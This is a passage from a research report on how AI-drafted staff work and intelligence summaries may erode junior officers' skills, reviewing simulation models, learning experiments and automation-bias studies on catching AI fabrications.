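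The savings arrive much sooner. By 2035, a team that had ten seniors in 2022 saves €367,000 a year in wages and loses work worth about €26,000. Its accounts do not show that the average junior's skill has fallen from 0.73 to 0.39, where 1 is full potential, or that training a junior to senior level would now take nine years of unaided practice instead of five.

The model fits armed forces well in one important respect, because they mostly promote from within. An army short of majors who understand enemy logistics cannot advertise for them. Some specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, join at a higher rank, and a force can recall reservists or hire retired officers as civilians, but these people also learned the work somewhere. Most commanders move to another post within a few years, so they also resemble the manager with the three-year horizon.

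Secrecy may make the military case worse. Catrinescu assumes that AI companies gradually learn to do the work that firms have in common, but cannot learn what is specific to one firm, such as its clients and old systems. The firm's unmet need in 2035 rises from zero when 20 percent of its work is firm-specific to 7.6 percent of the work when 80 percent is. Much of what an S-2 knows comes from classified reports that no outside company sees, so an intelligence section is closer to the 80 percent case unless the force trains models on its own files.

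Other features of Catrinescu's model fit the military badly. The firm in the model cuts staff to save money, whereas a military force still needs lieutenants to lead platoons, even if AI drafts its summaries. This mismatch matters less than it might because delegation, rather than job cuts, causes most of the model's fall in new senior staff.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that work done with AI contributes nothing to becoming a senior. The research on worked examples gives reason to doubt this, at least for beginners. Catrinescu concedes that juniors who have to answer for the AI's errors may learn where it fails, and calls the omission "a modelling choice rather than a finding". Several other inputs are also assumptions, including the skill of new entrants and how fast AI takes over common work. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the order of events, in which savings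 come before the shortage.

Catrinescu also simulates a remedy in which juniors do a fifth of the uncovered work unaided. The firm then produces seniors at 59 percent of the old rate, and their number stays within 2 percent of what the firm needs until 2050. However, the firm immediately begins to lose quality equal to about 4 percent of all work every year. A commander would have to accept some worse summaries now so that a later commander had better reviewers.

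### Who pays for training and who benefits

That later commander may well be in a different brigade. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, treats a profession's experts as a shared resource, like a pasture that every farmer can use and nobody looks after. Lovett, who works at NATO Special Operations University, describes a chain of six steps:

1. AI does entry-level work, and employers cut entry-level jobs.
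2. The juniors who remain produce good work without struggling through it.
3. Fewer people in each new cohort develop deep knowledge.
4. Later staff therefore cannot check AI output for errors of substance.
5. The risk grows as employers use more AI.
6. Nobody notices until a crisis, because staff still catch the obvious mistakes.

The garrison sentence in the invented brigade's summary is the kind of error that would slip past them.

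Lovett argues that employers used to train juniors without intending to, because they needed somebody to do junior work. Once AI does that work, an employer can save the cost of training and hire experts whom other employers have trained. If every employer does this, the supply of experts slowly runs down. Lovett expects that cuts beginning in 2023 would lead to a shortage of experienced people between 2030 and 2045.

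This is a prediction, as Lovett says, and most professions show no measurable disruption yet. The main evidence for the first step, the loss of junior jobs, is a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025. Payroll data can't show whether the second step is happening, in which the people who kept their jobs learn less. That step matters more than the first for a military that keeps commissioning lieutenants.

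Lovett's argument applies where AI does the tasks that novices used to learn from, schools cannot easily replace that experience, and employers recruit from a shared pool. The first condition plausibly holds for intelligence summaries. The second is less certain, because armed forces run more schools than most employers do. The third does not hold for an army as a whole, because it cannot hire trained majors from a competitor. An army that fails to train them suffers all the consequences itself, so it has a strong incentive to prevent a shortage.

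Inside the army, brigades are in much the same position as Lovett's employers. A commander who makes lieutenants draft by hand gets slower summaries this year, and then the personnel branch posts those lieutenants elsewhere. If the commander lets them use AI instead, the summaries come faster and the brigade later receives captains whom other brigades have trained. Unlike a civilian profession, an army has a headquarters that can order every brigade to keep up some unaided practice. Civilian intelligence agencies and contractors are closer to Lovett's case, since they can recruit analysts from the armed forces and from one another.

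### Whether better models make the reviewer's knowledge unnecessary

Lovett assumes that AI will go on needing human oversight. If models stop making mistakes that matter, a shortage of people who can spot them is harmless. A simple formula shows what this depends on:

fabrications passed = drafts × fabrication rate × share missed

The table applies it to invented figures, counting at most one fabrication per draft.

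| Case | Drafts | Fabrication rate | Share missed | Fabrications passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, experienced reviewers | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| Better model, inexperienced reviewers | 1,000 | 1% | 70% | 7 |
| Better model, inexperienced reviewers, three times the volume | 3,000 | 1% | 70% | 21 |
| Better model, no review at all | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 10 |
| Better model on unfamiliar material, inexperienced reviewers | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 35 |

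The objection is stronger than it may sound, because reviewers who miss 20 percent of fabrications reduce the number that get through by as much as a fivefold cut in the fabrication rate would. The better model without review is therefore as safe as the current one with experienced reviewers. The delay in the cohort example also supports the objection, since reviewers who learned on AI drafts don't appear until 2034, which gives models until then to improve.

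Extra volume could cancel the gain. With these figures, more fabrications get through than before if the number of drafts rises by more than 43 percent, which is easy to imagine when a draft takes seconds. Any harm depends on how the extra drafts are used, since reviewers now pass 0.7 fabrications per hundred drafts instead of 1. A commander who reads one summary every morning is better off, but a headquarters that acts on all 3,000 papers acts on about twice as many false statements as before.

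Recent forecasting results support the objection. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already compared AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. In a separate contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

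A lieutenant's judgment that the enemy will probably cross the river within 48 hours is a forecast, so a good AI system might soon make such judgments better than the captain who reviews them. Estimates also compare courses of action, for example by asking whether the enemy would still cross if the brigade moved its guns. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

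Forecasting contests also score only the probability, not the surrounding text. An AI system could give the right odds of a crossing in a summary that invents a garrison, and a commander might send a patrol to look for that garrison. The objection needs evidence on fabrication rates, but there seems to be no public figure for how often late-2026 models fabricate in staff papers or intelligence summaries. A general benchmark would be a poor substitute because a model has fewer chances to invent things when it condenses four reports than when it supplies background from memory.

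Some older evidence bears on the share of errors reviewers miss. Lovett cites a 2025 survey by Benzing and colleagues in which 60 percent of employees trusted AI output enough not to check it routinely. Expertise makes little difference if a reviewer doesn't check the output, which weakens the case for preserving expertise and for relying on review.

The fabrication rate may also rise when reviewers are needed most. A force that meets a new enemy, or an old one with new equipment, has fewer reliable documents for a model to draw on. If the rate went back up to 5 percent, inexperienced reviewers would pass 35 fabrications in 1,000 drafts where experienced ones would pass 10. Catrinescu simulates a similar shock in 2040, in which a quarter of all work suddenly moves beyond what AI covers. Twelve years later, the firm in the main simulation still has nobody competent to do 16 percent of its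 work, although the AI has regained most of its lost coverage of tasks common to firms.

A force could test the objection by having people audit a sample of drafts, but the result depends on who does the audit. If a model has a 5 percent fabrication rate, 300 drafts would contain about 15 fabrications. Auditors who miss 20 percent would find 12 of them. Auditors who miss 70 percent would find four or five and might report a rate of 1.5 percent, which would look like proof that the model no longer needed experienced reviewers. Auditors with plenty of time could trace more claims to their sources and narrow the difference, but the figure would be most reliable if the force did the audit before 2034.

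## Experiments in which people learn with AI and are tested without it

How soon a force runs short of experienced reviewers depends on how much its juniors learn from work that AI partly does for them. Ide's basic model assumes that AI doesn't reduce this learning, while Catrinescu's assumes that juniors learn nothing from such work. Experiments can measure the effect by randomly assigning people to practise with or without AI, then testing everyone without it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be weaker, busier or less interested than those who don't.

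In some of these experiments people learned less with AI, in others about the same amount, and in others more. The participants were students, online volunteers and civilian professionals.

### Mathematics and reading

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, who were revising mathematics they had already covered in class. One group could use GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 much as ChatGPT does. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions, which teachers had helped to write. The control group had only notes and a textbook. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four sessions of 90 minutes. In each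 session the students practised and then sat an exam without any help, so they had little time to forget what they had practised.

During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48 percent higher than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group did about the same. If the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) express this gap as 0.19 standard deviations, which means that the average GPT Base student did worse than about 58 percent of the control group.

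Bastani and colleagues found that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, and did not think they had learned any less. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm to learning, but it greatly raised practice scores without raising exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have misjudged how much both groups had learned.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The second experiment repeated this with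 an unaided pretest. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

| Task | People analysed | Solved unaided (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) | Difference in solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 SD |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 SD |
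| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 SD |

The second experiment is the most trustworthy. In the first, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who could not do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. More weak participants therefore stayed in the AI group than in the control group. The second experiment fixed this with a pretest, and the difference between the groups shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment had a pretest too, but it was only one question long, and there were far fewer participants.

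Ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have made adults forget how to do fractions. The control group had just worked through about a dozen problems by themselves, so some of their lead may come from fresh practice. In all three experiments, the difference between the groups in problems skipped is about half the difference in problems solved, so giving up could account for up to about half of the gap in scores. Participants lost no money by skipping a problem. A lieutenant can't skip the morning summary, but one who is used to instant answers might give up sooner on working out why the enemy needs 48 hours.

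### Reading and debugging code

A study of programmers comes closer to a reviewer's job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the study, calls them mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. All could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone took a quiz without AI immediately afterwards.

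The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point test, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin give this as 17 percent, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent.) The average programmer in the control group did better than about 77 percent of the AI group. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

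The quiz covered concepts, reading code, and debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin argue that people need all three to supervise AI-written code. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. If the same holds for staff work, a captain who learned with AI might understand every sentence of a summary and still approve a false claim about a garrison.

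Shen and Tamkin think the control group got better at debugging because it made more mistakes. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them without the assistant. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and with 26 people in each group the pattern could easily be due to chance. People answering a debugging question also know to look for an error, while people reading a summary are not told to expect one.

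Two pilot studies had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In the first, 35 percent of the no-AI group used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. A brigade that orders its lieutenants to draft without AI may have the same problem.

### Small effects and no effects

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave logic puzzles to 150 American graduates and analysed the results of 124. Each puzzle asked people to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked unaided for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to all but a control group, then unaided again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the position of one object per request. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

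On the final puzzles, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group offered cheaper help was slower. It averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group and 87 for the group offered more expensive help. On a measure combining speed and accuracy, the cheaper-help group improved about a third less than the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction almost one time in ten, so the evidence of harm is weak. The experiment was also a mild test, since four in ten of the people who could ask for help never did.

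People who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests they made had no effect. Wu and colleagues estimate that one extra minute of independent work, out of the 20 minutes, was associated with unaided answers about 2.5 percent faster. But people chose how long to think, so more determined people may simply have both thought longer and learned more.

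In *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny and colleagues gave people AI help with a task that required decisions in a changing situation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that people did better while they had the help, and that Karny and colleagues detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit after it was removed.

Shen and Tamkin describe a similar result from Wiles and colleagues, who studied consultants without a technical background doing data science. AI improved the consultants' technical abilities, but only while they had access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Shen and Tamkin also cite a study of everyday office writing, including performance reviews and welcome emails, in which people wrote better with AI but showed no improvement when they later wrote without it.

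These results are reassuring about an S-2 who already has the skill, but less so about a lieutenant who is supposed to acquire it. A consultant who can do data science only with an AI has not learned it. That may be acceptable in consulting, but a future reviewer needs to judge the work as well as get it done.

Whether the lieutenant has missed anything depends on what would have happened without AI. Trattner therefore recommends comparing people who practise with AI to two control groups, people who practise without it and people who don't practise at all. The AI group might learn less than the first and more than the second. The experiments by Bastani, Liu, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu had only the first kind of control group. Their results mostly mean that people gained less than they could have, not that AI took away a skill they already had. That is still a loss for a lieutenant who would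 really have practised.

### Essays and tutoring

Military writers often cite an MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), because it dealt with essay writing. Wu and colleagues summarise it as evidence that help from a language model may make writers think less about the task and do worse later without help. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples. *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a sceptical blog post by Goedecke, compares it with Shen and Tamkin's study and questions whether such work proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", a broad claim for which a small study is weak support.

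Contractor and Reyes ran a larger essay experiment and got the opposite result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the students could use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on the screen. The others could use a textbook-style reading and the web, but not AI. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without help. About a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without help.

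On the first test, the students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the control group, which averaged 56 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were only slightly better than the control group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were clearer and more relevant to the question.

This experiment is closer to a lieutenant's task than the others, because the students had to absorb unfamiliar material and write an analysis of it in limited time. It also challenges the idea that people must write to learn. The AI group spent 12 percent less time writing than the control group and 10 percent more time reading and searching, which may have been a good use of time for someone new to a subject.

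There are reasons for caution. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, although Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains only a modest part of the gain. The tests were also multiple-choice, and Schindler and Richter found that producing a text had almost no advantage over reading it when learning was tested that way, though this objection doesn't apply to the second essay. Finally, the students were strong, and those with better grades and entrance scores tended to gain more.

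The students also had a reason to learn. The researchers told them that tests would follow, and every correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Shen and Tamkin's programmers earned a flat fee and had instructions to finish fast. These incentives may explain part of the difference in results, though the tasks differed in many other ways. A lieutenant with a summary due at 07:00 is in much the same position as the programmers, but would have more in common with the students if he or she knew that the S-2 would ask hard questions at 07:30.

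AI systems designed to teach have produced still larger benefits. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. The 194 students studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, one topic with the tutor and the other in class. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. The journal version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), stresses that the classes used active learning, a well-regarded method in which students work on problems together while the lecturer gives feedback.

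The tutor was very different from an ordinary chatbot. Kestin supplied it with the feedback notes prepared for the class, and KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reports that the tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before revealing the answer. A comparable system in the brigade would need an experienced S-2 to write exercises and feedback on them in advance. The study compared the tutor with a class, so it also does not show whether the students would have learned more or less by working alone.

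Simple hints can help too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints gained 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those without help. They also gained more than those with human tutors' hints, but that difference could be due to chance.

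Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from experiments in which AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from those in which it acted as a coach. The average is a poor guide to staff work because many of the gains came from systems built for teaching, whereas GenAI.mil offers general-purpose chatbots to people with work to finish.

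### Answers, hints and first attempts

The trial in Turkey is the best evidence that hints are safer than answers. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same underlying model and were assigned at random, but only GPT Base reduced exam scores. GPT Tutor also had more guidance from teachers, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from withholding solutions.

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. When tested without it, they solved 65 percent of the problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group's 77 percent.

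The remaining 12 percent said they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89 percent of the problems. An assistant they didn't use can't explain why they did so much better than the control group. They were probably already more able or more determined, which a pretest of three easy problems might not have shown. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of those who asked for hints.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI group by how they had worked.

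| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix and check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

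The best scores came from two people who let the AI make the first attempt. Research on worked examples gives reason to expect that this can work if the learner then studies the result. But two people are far too few to support a conclusion, and programmers who ask good questions about finished code may have been better programmers already. The worst scores came from those who kept asking the assistant to find their mistakes. Writing a summary by hand and then having a model check it seems sensible, but a lieutenant who does this may miss practice at finding mistakes, which is the practice that matters most for reviewing.

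Other evidence suggests that people learn more when they try a problem before asking the AI for help. Kestin's tutor encouraged this, and in the logic puzzles people who thought for longer before asking for help improved more. None of these experiments varied only whether people saw the AI's answer before or after their own attempt, so it is hard to say how much the attempt itself helps and how much of the benefit arises because people who make one are more likely to think about the answer.

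Contractor and Reyes found a similar division among their students. About half of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work, mainly by drafting the essay. The first group kept its lead on the tests a week later. The second group's essays were better entirely because of the AI, and the improvement disappeared when they wrote alone. Both groups had the same chatbot, so a unit could not guarantee either result by choosing a particular product.

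Feedback also differed between the groups in some of these experiments. A program with a serious mistake usually fails when run, so Shen and Tamkin's control group knew at once that it had something to fix. Wu and colleagues showed everyone the solution after each puzzle. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people saw the correct solution only after a wrong answer, so those who copied from the assistant rarely saw a correction. The control groups therefore got feedback on their mistakes as well as practice.

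Lieutenants often get no such feedback. If nobody comments on their drafts, they probably learn less from writing them unaided than these experiments suggest, and lose less by handing them to AI. The results apply best to a section where the captain reads drafts closely and sends them back.

### How far the results apply to staff work

Liu and colleagues' participants used AI for about ten minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's used it for about half an hour. Even the Turkish students had only four sessions. A lieutenant might use a model on several hundred days. Over that time, small losses could add up, or the lieutenant could learn to use the model more wisely.

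*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats this as a general measurement problem. Experiments can detect whether people are acquiring a skill, but only on a small scale, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. The paper does not argue that AI is already known to be eroding learning at scale. Some studies have followed people for longer, including one that tracked Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months, but they did not assign AI use at random.

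Most of the unaided tests came within minutes of practice, which could make AI look either worse or better than it is. If people do badly because they have just lost a tool and are less willing to try, the effect may be gone by the next day. But an immediate test can also hide the benefit of harder practice, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. Results from later tests are mixed. Contractor and Reyes found that most of the gain remained after a week, whereas Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse, and the difference lasted.

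The experiments are also limited by the models they used. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, as did the Middlebury researchers. Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between short and long periods of use. It suggests that the learning tasks rarely needed the better model's extra abilities.

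That is some reassurance about using older studies, but both versions were chatbots that responded only when asked. An agent that collects the overnight reports and delivers a finished summary leaves even less for a lieutenant to do. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to harm learning more, because their users don't have to think about what to ask. More capable models might also be better tutors for people who ask them to teach.

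The biggest gap is that these experiments measured whether people could later do a task alone, while reviewers have to find fabrications in something that looks finished. A person could be slow at the first and good at the second, or the reverse. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles the help was always correct, and Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the right answers in advance, so people had little reason to doubt the help they got. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest to measuring the second skill, but they tested knowledge of a programming library that people had first seen less than an hour before.

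Rani and colleagues studied people who checked claims with AI over four weeks. Trattner reports that the AI made them more accurate while they used it, but that their accuracy before getting its help did not detectably improve from week to week. On new claims that they judged immediately after using the AI, their accuracy fell over the four weeks. Nobody in the study practised without AI for comparison, so the decline might have come from the AI or from something else, such as boredom.

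## Experiments on whether knowledge helps people catch AI errors

To catch a fabrication, a reviewer needs the knowledge to notice it, the willingness to look and enough time. Reviewers mainly need knowledge to catch the garrison sentence in the brigade's summary, but they need only be willing to open the patrol's report to catch the sixteen vehicles at the ford.

The main worry about AI drafting is that reviewers will lose the knowledge they need to catch errors. Researchers have tested how much knowledge helps by giving people wrong AI advice and recording who followed it. None of the experiments below involved officers or analysts checking a language model's draft, and few cleanly separate the effect of knowledge from that of willingness to question the AI.

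### Radiologists with different levels of experience

The clearest comparison across levels of expertise comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

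| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. The middle group did only slightly better than the inexperienced group, so the benefit of experience may take many years to appear. When the suggestion was correct, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that saw only those cases could not have told which radiologists to rely on when the AI was wrong.

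The figures compare how well the radiologists read images with correct suggestions and with wrong ones, but they don't include how well the radiologists read images alone. Part of each fall therefore comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, rather than from being misled by a wrong one. Sánchez also warns against applying the numbers to real screening, because 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient depended on the answers. So many errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, while the lack of consequences may have made them less careful.

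A radiologist with many years of practice knows more than a beginner, but is probably also more confident about disagreeing with a machine. A smaller experiment suggests that this confidence may matter. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm.

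Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Expertise appears to have fully protected the most experienced readers, although each group probably had just three people.

Without AI, beginners were as good as the most experienced readers at recognising that nothing was wrong, so they apparently knew enough to get these scans right. They abandoned the right answer when the AI disagreed. With so few readings, equal scores could hide a real difference in knowledge. But if confidence rather than knowledge protected the experienced readers, an army's captains would still need a way to gain it, and years of unaided practice are an obvious source.

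Readers can also fail to use knowledge they have. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the typical reader found 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent with the AI. The same people read under both conditions, so a difference in knowledge does not explain the drop. A captain might similarly overlook the importance of a fuel delivery because the model's summary left it out.

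Warnings do not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including some experts, did so even when researchers had told them that the system was unreliable.

### Physicians with advice from a language model

Unlike radiologists, staff reviewers judge text rather than images. The experiment closest to their work is a randomised trial, also in Sánchez's review, of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. For one group, the researchers planted serious clinical errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group whose advice was unaltered.

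The trial showed that these physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice despite their medical education and 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also did not compare senior physicians with junior ones.

Another trial in the review suggests one reason text may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing from them.

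Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not tell when to accept the advice. A reader can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the physicians may have asked the model poor questions. If Sánchez is right, the case for expertise is strongest for documents like estimates, because a reviewer who could not have worked out when the enemy would cross the river would struggle to judge a model's answer.

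*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites separate studies showing that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than other clinicians do, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Together, these findings suggest that juniors are most likely to accept errors in text that is hard to check, but the two factors need to be tested together.

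Some of the danger is not specific to AI. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Captains must have approved plausible mistakes by human drafters too, but they knew who had written each draft and could be more careful with a lieutenant in the first week than with one in the second year.

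### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Teaching reviewers about AI might be an easier way to protect them than teaching them the subject. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the effect of knowledge about AI in a national security task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using three features such as the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an identification, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

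People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate AI background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate it.

These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean better judgment. A more informative result is that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that were improvements rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Knowing about AI may therefore make up for some lack of skill at the task. But Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background rather than assigning it, so people who knew about AI may also have been more attentive.

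Horowitz and Kahn also looked at skill in the task itself. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25 percent of AI recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. This difference is not good evidence that expertise helps, because few participants had any. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would produce 2.5, so many of the perfect scores must have been lucky. Because everyone saw their results, the practice rounds probably affected confidence more than they measured skill, and Horowitz and Kahn treat them as a measure of self-confidence.

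Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores, AI background and several other differences, gave 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

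This is direct evidence from future officers, and it is encouraging. Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record than civilians did, changing their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and decision-making may be responsible, but say they can't prove it.

Something other than learning about AI may have protected the cadets from following wrong advice. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent, so many civilians may have been guessing because they had little reason to try. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. In the combined data, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, as it probably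 would have if learning about AI had protected the cadets.

The cadets also made no better use of good advice, as both groups rejected correct recommendations in about 45 percent of trials. A reviewer who rejects many statements will catch more fabrications but also remove true statements that the commander needed.

### Motivation and time pressure

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) comes closest to isolating willingness and time. It used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say ten. Almost any adult knows enough to solve this, so mistakes mostly come from not stopping to think.

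The researchers set a chatbot based on GPT-4o to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong.

Those averages include people who ignored the chatbot. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

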